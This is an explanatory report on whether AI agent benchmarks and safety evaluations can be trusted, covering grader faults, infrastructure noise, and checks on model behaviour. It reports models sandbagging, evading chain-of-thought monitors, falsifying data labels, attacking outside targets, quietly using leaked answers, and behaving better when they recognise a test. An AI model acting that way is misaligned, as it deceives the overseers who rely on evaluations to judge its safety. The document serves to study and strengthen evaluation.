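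Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. The original exploits almost entirely stopped working, but when BenchJack searched the patched versions for new ones, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same environment, BenchJack could usually bypass the patch, and those benchmarks needed a redesign. On the four better-designed benchmarks, up to three rounds of attack and repair brought the share below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. A different attacker might still find exploits on those two that BenchJack missed.

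### Testing the harness as software

Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, borrowed a method from software engineering called fault injection, in which testers plant known defects in a program to see whether its tests notice them. Here the program was the grader. Chen's test suite has eight checks, three of which are control runs:

- An agent that does nothing must fail, and so must one that announces the right result without making the required changes.
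- The reference solution must pass.
- An accepted alternative spelling must pass.

The other five checks concern what grading does to the environment:

- Grading must not change the environment.
- Grading the same run twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
- The order in which the harness grades runs must not matter.
- If the grader crashes, it must restore the environment and report the error.
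- When a session ends, the environment must still be as the agent left it.

Chen planted seven kinds of defect in the graders for τ-bench's retail and airline sections and for a small synthetic benchmark. In three kinds, the grader left changes behind after grading. It never undid its changes to the database, undid them only when grading succeeded, or failed to restore the record of the agent's actions. In the other four, the grader gave verdicts that depended on grading order, passed everything, ignored the database, or was too strict about wording.

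Variants of these defects gave 63 combinations of fault and grader. Chen could show that the planted fault changed the grader's behaviour in 57 of them, and the full suite caught 54 of those. A more basic set of checks caught 34. The full suite took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long, or about 11 minutes instead of six for the retail section.

The audit also exposed a real fault. To decide whether an agent has succeeded, τ-bench's grading function resets the database, carries out the reference solution in it, and compares the result with the state the agent left. It never restores the agent's version. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software, which uses the first verdict. But Chen's harness graded each run again after the session ended, when the database held the result of the reference solution instead of the agent's. Other developers had already reported the side effect, and Chen measured how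 much damage it could do.

The recorded success rate over 4,320 runs was 94.3%, but it fell to 65.5% when Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. The four agents lost between 24 and 34 points each, and the top scorer, at 98.0%, dropped to third place. A test run with an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye would have revealed the fault, because such an agent passed the database check. The test would have had to use the same harness as the real runs, because the grading function on its own gave the correct result the first time.

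Chen then changed parts of the setup that score tables rarely mention. In one experiment, a single agent did the same retail tasks with its policy document, tool descriptions or error messages translated from English into Chinese. Its success rate rose by 5.1 points with a translated policy, 9.6 points with translated tool descriptions and 5.6 points with all three translated. A comparison between models can therefore be misleading if their setups differ. The grader isn't necessarily faulty, because the agent may have worked better with the translated documents. The English runs came from an earlier batch, so an unannounced change to the model could explain part of the difference.

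The effect of language also varied with the tasks. When the simulated customer wrote in Chinese, the share of runs in which one agent broke down into a series of near-empty replies rose from 6.5% to 13.2% in the retail section but fell from 9.7% to 4.3% in the airline section. An evaluator therefore can't measure the effect of language on one set of tasks and apply the same correction to another.

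### What planted faults prove

Suppose an evaluator plants 30 faults and the checks catch all of them. The checks might still miss some faults of the same kind. If they miss a share *p* of such faults, the chance of catching *n* independent ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

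If the checks catch all 30 faults in a test, the evaluator can rule out a miss rate much above 10% with 95% confidence, but not one of 8 or 9%. A common shortcut, 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of faults, gives an upper bound of exactly 10%. To bring the bound below 1%, the checks would have to catch 299 faults without a miss.

The calculation assumes that the faults are independent, but planted faults often aren't. Chen's three misses were all the same fault in three graders. Treating all 57 combinations as independent gives an upper bound of about 13%, while counting only the 21 distinct faults, of which the suite missed one, gives about 21%. Because Chen designed all the faults, neither figure estimates how often the suite would miss a fault that arose by accident.

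The missed fault was a grader that suppressed its own errors. The check for crashes works only if the grader reports them, so the suite recorded the check as "not applicable" and did not flag a problem. Evaluators should investigate a "not applicable" result before treating the check as passed.

Chen also found a fault outside the planted classes. τ-bench's grader accepts a required number even when it appears inside a longer number, so an answer of 1250 could pass where the correct answer is 125. The repaired grader passed all eight checks with this fault still in it, because none of them submitted a nearly correct number. A wrong-answer control run with a near-miss would have found the fault, so the choice of which faults to test for matters as much as how many are tested.

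The suite can't be applied to every benchmark either. Chen tried it on a second, independently built one, but could not reconstruct the correct final state from the benchmark's records. Chen therefore had no reference solution to test the grader with, and reported no detection rate.

### Noise from time limits, memory and shared state

A pipeline can pass every control run and still give different scores on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a case from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The company's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of machine errors. Anthropic's system shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the memory specified for the task, whereas the leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed it briefly.

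Anthropic measured the effect of resource limits by running the same Claude model with the same scaffold under six settings, from strict enforcement of the specified resources to no limit. From the strictest setting to the unlimited one, machine errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

As resources were raised to three times the specified amount, errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate did not measurably improve, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6. The extra memory let agents use methods that would otherwise have been impossible, such as installing large software packages for a statistics task that a short program could also solve. Anthropic concluded that moderate extra resources make the test more reliable,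 but unlimited resources change what it measures.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic coding benchmarks unless the settings are documented and matched. It recommends that each task specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container shuts down. The two levels should be chosen so that scores at each differ by no more than chance.

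Time limits can matter even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed attempts on their repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.1, ran out of time. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold. Most of that gap disappeared when both scaffolds had 32 times as long. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex mostly made the models faster, but someone comparing the original scores might have thought it made them more capable.

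*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the time and memory limits raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks. The five that the paper names are all among the 28 that Buchanan and colleagues repaired, but agents still passed four of them less than 20% of the time under the repaired version's normal limits. Low scores on those four may therefore still reflect the limits more than a lack of skill.

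Buchanan and colleagues excluded about 27% of attempts from their analysis of why agents failed because of problems such as service interruptions and crashed containers. Excluding such attempts keeps machine faults from counting against a model, but it can inflate a score if demanding tasks crash more often. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of excluded attempts for each task and model.

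State left over from an earlier run causes errors that more time or memory won't fix. KernelBench once left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where later programs could read them. A simple way to check for this is to run the same controls in two different orders and compare the grades. To test time and memory limits, evaluators can run the reference solution repeatedly, with as many tasks running at once as in the real evaluation. Buchanan and colleagues set the limits they repaired to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and grader needed.

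### Repeating the tests after each change

Before its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to exploit it. Within months, its public trackers had more than 50 open reports of defective tasks. Repairing the tasks changed individual agents' scores by up to 12 points and moved agents by up to three places, although the overall ranking stayed much the same.

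A repair can introduce a new fault. If a maintainer loosens a grader to accept an unusual correct answer, the grader may also start accepting wrong ones. Buchanan and colleagues found that some proposed repairs dealt only with the visible symptom, for example by broadening what the grader accepts. Evaluators should repeat all five control runs after a repair, because rerunning only the one that failed would not reveal the new fault.

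Terminal-Bench's maintainers can now run two automatic checks on each proposed change. One rebuilds the task and runs its reference solution, and the other uses an AI auditor to review the instructions and past attempts. A person makes the final decision. The team tried the auditor on 34 tasks from the Harbor-Index collection. The auditor flagged 14, and people confirmed defects in 12 of them. But they also found faults it had missed, including an incorrect reference answer. Running the reference solution can't catch that kind of error, because its output is checked against the same wrong answer.

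The notes for version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench explain how its version numbers show what evaluators must redo after a change. A new first number means that the tasks, tools or resources have changed, so evaluators must run the agents again. A new second number means that only the grader has changed, so they can regrade existing runs. A new third number covers changes that leave old results valid, such as documentation edits and more reliable reference solutions. Websites and software packages can change without the maintainers releasing a new version, so evaluators also need to rerun the reference solutions shortly before each evaluation.

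## Testing whether the model behaves as the evaluation assumes

Unlike the scripts used in control runs, a model can fail on purpose, refuse a task or suspect that it is in a test, so five assumptions about the model need separate checks.

| Assumption | Effect on the result if false | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is trying | Capability looks too low | Search the transcripts for a plan to fail, or remove the reason to fail and retest | Underperformance that leaves no written trace |
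| It behaves as it would outside a test | Usually looks too safe, sometimes too dangerous | Count the runs in which it mentions a test, or vary the test's realism | Suspicion it doesn't write down |
| It is not refusing | Capability looks too low | Count refusals separately and rescore | Weak answers that are really partial refusals |
| It has not seen the answers | Capability looks too high | Retest on tasks newer than its training data | New tasks that closely resemble old ones |
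| The tested version and settings match the claim | Can move either way | Log which model gave each answer, and repeat a sample on the released version | Small differences and unannounced changes |

### Failing on purpose

In one published test, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes sandbagged without being instructed to, after learning that a high score on a set of questions would block its deployment. OpenAI reports that it did so in 1.7% of samples late in its capability training and in 10.8% by the time of release. In ordinary capability tests, models aren't told that a high score will be penalized, so these rates don't show how often models sandbag in those tests.

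The most common check is to search transcripts for signs of sandbagging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, describes an audit of 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. A grader model rated none of them above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If the grader caught every case, the 3/*n* shortcut would put the share of sandbagged runs below about 0.4%. Graders miss some cases, so the audit's value depends on the grader's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags.

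One way to measure sensitivity is to order a model to sandbag and check whether a monitor detects it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a test on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, obeyed the order, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the models were also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of Sol's sandbagging but less than 11% of Astra's. On an internal coding benchmark, it caught none of Astra's.

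The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also sees the model's actions, caught almost no sandbagging on WMDP by either model, even when the models weren't told to hide it. A deliberately wrong answer to a multiple-choice question looks the same as an honest mistake. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly.

If the grader in Anthropic's audit were as weak as the monitor that caught 11%, its clean result would only put the share of sandbagged runs below about 3.4%, or 3 / (800 × 0.11). That is a pessimistic illustration, because OpenAI had told Astra to hide what it was doing, and the models and graders also differ. When OpenAI told Astra only that its reasoning was being monitored, the monitor did about as well as when OpenAI told Astra nothing about monitoring.

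The drop from nearly 100% to under 11% between two successive models also means evaluators need to measure a monitor's sensitivity again for each model. Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed instructions about how to reason 60.9% of the time, while Sol did so 16.1% of the time. Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, estimated that Astra could solve mathematics problems of about 31 minutes without any written reasoning, compared with under four minutes for Sol.

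Two other checks don't depend on the model's written reasoning. An evaluator can reverse the incentive by telling the model that a low score will block deployment. If the score then rises, the earlier failures did not come from a lack of skill. This check misses a model that disbelieves the instructions or has another reason to fail. The evaluator can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and look for a sudden jump in success, as in the register for the network test. A copy that learns quickly can cause a false alarm, and a model that keeps underperforming throughout the training would produce no jump.

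### How often models mention a test

A model has evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which would make it look safer than it is. Developers usually measure awareness by having another model search the tested model's chain of thought for remarks about being in a test.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. The comparison is with GPT-5.5 rather than Astra's immediate predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought.

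Astra appeared to behave much better than Sol in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra showed high awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days to test it.

The rate of awareness depends heavily on the test. OpenAI also took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model write a new final turn in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of these runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Awareness has not risen with every release. Anthropic found significantly more spoken awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, but found Mythos 5.1 in line with its predecessors.

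Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a model may act carelessly if it thinks nothing is real. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for example by offering malicious code to an open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500 runs.

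Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about what it would do on a real network. But AISI could not assume that Astra attacked only in those cases, since models from other developers had already mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

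### Why spoken awareness is an imperfect measure

A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a fall in how often models mention being tested doesn't mean that they recognise fewer tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two successive Claude models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being in a test in 11.0% of runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 2.3%. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

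Asking the model afterwards isn't a reliable measure either, because the question itself may make the model think of a test. The 45.5% figure therefore doesn't measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised the test while working.

Training can change what a model writes as well as what it does. OpenAI tracks a broader category called metagaming, which is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight outside the scenario. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples late in capability training to 2.7% at release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader.

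Researchers have tried to detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, on six models with downloadable weights. At its best layer in each model, the probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

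However, the models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge found no sign of them doing so in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The probe's and judge's scores for the same prompt were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. This may be because the models recognise many tests without saying so, or because the probe partly detects differences in subject and style between benchmark questions and ordinary chats.

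To separate these explanations, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations with three kinds of detector, including probes similar to those of Heidari and colleagues. None consistently did better than chance.

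The detectors did poorly, but the model mainly recognised exam questions. With no extra instructions, it added the symbol to 90.8% of its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and to none of its answers on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests. A detector might do better or worse on the kind of awareness that affects safety tests.

Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short text descriptions. In one scenario, Mythos 5.1 talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it. It behaved well, and nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but one description of its activations read "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". In other transcripts, the descriptions suggested that the model thought it was in a fake environment and took a forbidden action anyway. Anthropic chose transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged,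 mostly from an early version of the model, so they don't show how often the model is aware of being tested without saying so.

### Experiments on whether awareness changes behaviour

Runs in which the model is aware of being tested can differ from the rest for reasons other than awareness. For example, an obvious trap may cause both suspicion and good behaviour. To learn whether awareness itself changes behaviour, researchers have to vary the test or the model's beliefs.

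OpenAI tried to make its coding simulation realistic. A judge model that compared a simulated run with the original picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in the simulation, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. After OpenAI removed every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. Test awareness that the models expressed therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result here, but Astra could still have behaved better because it recognised the test without saying so.

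OpenAI and Apollo also varied the incentive in the sandbagging test. During o3's training, awareness rose sharply when the instructions said that a high score would block deployment, but it did not rise when they said that a low score would. A model's awareness rate can therefore change with the incentive, so evaluators can't apply the rate from one test to another, even if the questions are the same.

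Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents stated that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they stated the reverse. The researchers then measured the difference in behaviour:

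grader gap = (rate of a behaviour when the grader rewards it and the leadership opposes it) − (rate when the grader opposes it and the leadership wants it)

If a model is honest in 80% of runs when it believes the grader rewards honesty, and in 30% when it believes the leadership wants honesty but the grader doesn't reward it, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that ignored the grader would have a gap of zero or less.

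In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. In both this test and the log test, an early training version of o3 had a small gap in honesty, and a late version had a large one. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat its graders. On a harmless question of coding style, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

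These experiments show that a model can be honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty, and such a model could score very well on a safety test. But the o3 versions had not yet received safety training, so the size of the effect may differ in a released model.

Studies that edit a model's reasoning have found effects of different sizes on its behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about a test changed how often a model acted covertly. They also cite Knecht and colleagues, who found small effects at most when they made similar edits to models with downloadable weights. The two studies used different models and measured different behaviour, so both results could be right.

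Anthropic suppressed activation patterns linked to evaluation awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, reports that this made the model cooperate more with misuse. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the overall rate of misaligned behaviour stayed below that of two earlier Claude models tested without suppression. These results suggest that awareness had improved the model's scores but accounted for only part of its lead over the earlier models. But the suppression may have been incomplete, in which case the true effect of awareness would be larger.

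### Does awareness invalidate a good safety result?

Some evaluators have treated a model's awareness of being tested as a reason to discard a result. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test of blackmail and other extreme behaviour for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the test consisted of variants of only three scenarios, and that the model had often recognised all three as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised them in the remaining runs without saying so. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment for a similar reason. OpenAI has suggested that evaluators can treat tests with a lot of metagaming much like tests whose answers the model saw in training.

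Some developers still use results from models that may recognise tests, but add a warning. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5's internal states could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on its behaviour. OpenAI still presents Astra's results as some evidence of better alignment, but says they should be interpreted in light of the model's awareness of being tested.

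The two sides disagree partly about how much silent awareness there is. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 runs and mentions a test in 500 of them. Suppose also that it never misbehaves when it is aware, so only the unaware runs count as evidence. The 3/*n* shortcut then gives these bounds:

| Silent awareness | Unaware runs | Upper bound on misbehaviour when unaware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.6% |
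| 450 runs | 50 | 6% |
| 500 runs | 0 | No bound |

With no awareness, the bound would have been 0.3%. Spoken awareness alone only doubles it, but widespread silent awareness could make the result worthless. The calculation deliberately overstates the effect of awareness by assuming that it removes all misbehaviour, which the experiments don't suggest. It could still understate the effect if the model most easily recognises the scenarios where it is most tempted to misbehave, as may be the case.

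Discarding the result makes sense for a test like the one Anthropic withheld, which repeats a few recognisable scenarios many times. For a broad audit with many different scenarios, the evidence favours keeping the result but giving it less weight. Comparisons between models also need care, because a newer model can look safer only because it recognises more of the tests. A bad result is usually more reliable than a good one, unless the model may have misbehaved because it thought the scenario wasn't real.

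### Refusals scored as failures

A refusal normally earns no marks, so a capability test can understate what a model can do. Kirgis and colleagues distinguish hard refusals, in which the model openly declines, from soft refusals, in which it stops engaging without explaining why. Soft refusals are harder to count because they look like ordinary failures.

OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's 80% warning threshold. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose by 16 questions to 90.00%. How OpenAI scored those questions therefore determined whether Astra crossed the threshold.

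The adjusted score is an upper bound, because Astra might not have known the answers to all 16 refused questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out when it scores its tests. That method would give 38 correct out of 44, or about 86%. If Astra had known none of the 16 answers and guessed among the four choices, it would have scored about 70%. The upper bound is the safer figure to compare with a safety threshold.

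Evaluators can also test a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained not to refuse. But this is a different model and may not be equally capable. In a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary version 0.40. In a test about coronaviruses, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, with 0.45 against 0.42. Running both versions and taking the higher score reduces the risk of underestimating the model.

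Refusals raise the score on a safety test, and a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so the test also needs harmless requests. SecureBio found that a version of Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol, but answered fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol.

### Answers the model has already seen

Contamination occurs when a model has seen a benchmark's answers, or something close to them, before the test. It raises the score, and the grader can't distinguish a remembered answer from one the model worked out. Agents with internet access can also look answers up during a run. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents found solutions in blog posts or went to the benchmark's own dataset.

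Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to attack known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It did so even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. OpenAI thought the score might be inflated, partly because in one transcript Astra failed to exploit the flaw in the task, so it recalled a different historical flaw and successfully exploited that one instead.

OpenAI then built a new set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol and found two previously unknown flaws, so memory can't explain all of its lead. But a lower score on new tasks would not measure contamination exactly, because the new tasks may also be harder. The same problem affects METR's comparison of private and public tasks.

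Even new or private questions can leak information about their answers. In a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other, OpenAI did not tell the model that only one of five candidates was correct. Some training versions of Astra inferred this from an environment setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI found the leak by reading transcripts and has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

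Evaluators shouldn't rely on the model to report that it has found a leaked answer. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks with the solution left in the files. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user.

### Testing a different model from the one in the claim

A developer may give evaluators an early version of a model, or one with different safeguards from the released product. Apollo tested a "near-final" version of Astra, for example. The results from such a version can be higher or lower than the released product's would be.

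Some mismatches arise during the test. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards flagged a question, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. If Opus 4.8 passed 60% of those tasks and Fable 5 would have passed 80%, the substitution would lower the overall score by 0.08 × 20, or 1.6 points.

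Evaluators could easily miss the substitution. According to DeepLearning.AI, the answer looked normal in the Claude Code scaffold, and only a separate log entry recorded the substitution. Artificial Analysis kept the substitute answers in its score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The first score is more relevant to customers, who would also get the substitute answers. Neither score measures Fable 5's ability alone, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered the question.

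Safeguards can also make a product behave slightly worse in some respects. Anthropic repeated part of its behavioural audit of Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on and found minor declines on several measures. The safeguards sometimes handed a conversation to an older model that was less well aligned. A safety result for Fable 5.1 alone would therefore slightly overstate the product's safety.

The target's settings also matter. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser, but experts then found that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, so the result applied only to a weaker target. Astra needed another 12 hours to defeat the public release. A wrong setting can also go unnoticed until after publication. OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, 19 days after releasing the model, because it had misconfigured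 the original runs.

Logging the model and settings behind every answer catches substitutions like those that affected Fable 5. An evaluator can check for other differences by repeating a sample of tasks on the released version, but a small sample reveals only large changes. With 200 independent runs per version and a pass rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 10 percentage points, so a real drop of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

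## Reading transcripts to check what a score means

To count refusals, remarks about being tested and leaked answers, somebody has to read the records of what the model did. Evaluators can also use these records to test assumptions about the environment and the grader. For example, only an agent's commands show whether it repaired the login page or copied the repair. Kirgis and colleagues call the systematic study of such records log analysis, and argue that evaluations of agents aren't credible without it.

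### What a transcript has to contain

Kirgis and colleagues divide the record of a run into three parts. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution is the loop in which the model reasons, calls tools and receives replies. Outputs are the final submission and its grading. The table applies this division to the four kinds of assumed property.

| Assumption about | Inputs to record | Execution to record | Outputs to record |
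|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Starting files, tools and network rules | Every command and the full reply, including errors | The files the agent left behind |
| The grader | The task description as the agent saw it | Enough of the agent's work to judge it by hand | The submission, the grader's instructions and its decision |
| The model | System prompt, version and settings | Chain of thought, and which model gave each answer | Why the run stopped |
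| Statistics and interpretation | Task, attempt number and limits | Time and tokens used | Excluded runs and the reasons |

Reconstructing the inputs can be difficult because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions. In one evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, the benchmark's prompt called for the agent to abstain, while the scaffold's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible. Anyone who read only the benchmark's prompt would have thought the agent was disobeying instructions.

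Error messages also belong in the record. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, the error messages contained a folder path with the word "benchmark" in it, which revealed to the model that it was in an evaluation. Researchers only discovered this later (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*).

When an agent delegates work, evaluators need a record for every sub-agent. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, analysed one run in which an agent used almost 13 million tokens to write a machine-learning paper. Sub-agents generated 89% of those tokens, so a transcript of the main agent alone would have omitted most of the work.

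Even a complete transcript isn't enough to check every assumption. It doesn't show whether a grader read the model's chain of thought during training, or whether the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't write that down.

### Four principles

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for log analysis:

1. Define a validity target. Decide whether the analysis will test the step from score to skill, the step from skill to use outside the test, or the safety of the agent's actions.
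2. Confirm that the record contains the parts this target needs.
3. Get reliable labels. Write a rubric (a decision procedure in plain language), refine it on example transcripts, and compare its labels with people's labels on transcripts that played no part in the refining.
4. Quantify the link between the labels and the outcomes.

How much proof the analysis needs depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. An evaluator who wants to know whether a coding agent ever deletes a database needs only a few confirmed cases. The search should flag too much rather than too little, because people can easily dismiss false alarms about something so rare. An evaluator who wants to show that some habit makes agents more successful has to worry about false alarms and misses equally, because either can bias the result.

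The fourth principle starts with a count of how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the cheating occurs in runs that failed anyway, cheating has hardly inflated the score. The next step is to calculate a risk ratio. If agents succeed in 30% of the runs in which they write their own tests and in 20% of the others, the ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. That doesn't prove that writing tests helps, since agents may write them mostly on easier tasks. Kirgis and colleagues recommend controlling for differences between tasks and models, and making causal claims only with an experiment or something close to it.

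### How the airline study found its faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tried their principles on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. In each task, an agent talks to a customer played by another model, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The 13 agents all had the same simple scaffold and used models including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The study measured reliability with pass^5, an estimate of the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. If the agent succeeded in *c*ᵢ of its *n*ᵢ attempts at task *i*, and there are *T* tasks, then

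pass^*k* = (1/*T*) × Σᵢ C(*c*ᵢ, *k*) / C(*n*ᵢ, *k*), with *k* = 5,

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With exactly five attempts, a task counts only if all five succeed. An agent with an independent 80% chance on every attempt would score 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The researchers first looked for tasks with success rates below 5% across all the agents, and for tasks on which the more capable agents failed relatively often. A sound task should rarely defeat stronger agents more than weaker ones. They used what they found to write a rubric, which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied in five steps:

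1. Stop unless the benchmark marked the run as a failure.
2. Stop if the agent clearly broke the written policy.
3. Stop if the agent ignored the customer's main requests.
4. Look for a conflict between the expected answer and the policy or database, or for instructions with several reasonable readings.
5. Report a fault in the benchmark only if such a problem best explains the failure.

Both models had to cite evidence from the transcript, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. The 25 faults they confirmed included a flight whose date differed between the reservation and the database, an upgrade tool that changed only the price, and a grader that rejected correct cancellations because the data types didn't match.

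If the average pass^5 of 40.0% without the faulty tasks is right, the original 20.8% understated the agents' reliability by 48%, since 20.8 is 52% of 40.0. The faulty tasks are half the set, so the two averages imply a pass^5 of only about 1.6% on them, because (40.0 + 1.6) / 2 = 20.8. The 48% figure is correct only if agents would do as well on repaired versions of those tasks as they did on the other 25, which the study did not test.

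The study also compared the model reviewers, and an earlier review by a team at Amazon, with the researchers' own judgments:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Faulty tasks caught, of 25 | Sound tasks wrongly flagged, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |
| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 4 |

Both models had high sensitivity, at 92% and 96%, but low specificity, at 52% and 64%. They narrowed down what people had to check, but deleting every task they flagged would have removed many sound ones. The sensitivity figures may be too high, because the researchers had the models' first set of labels before they made their own. The researchers' judgments are also uncertain, since they agreed with the Amazon team on 41 of the 50 tasks, about as often as Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each team.

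A second analysis concerned how the agents might behave in real use. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer was instructed to push for something the policy forbade. A model reviewed the transcripts and counted how often each agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, a difference that an airline comparing only pass^5 scores would have missed.

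### Scoring faults in other benchmarks

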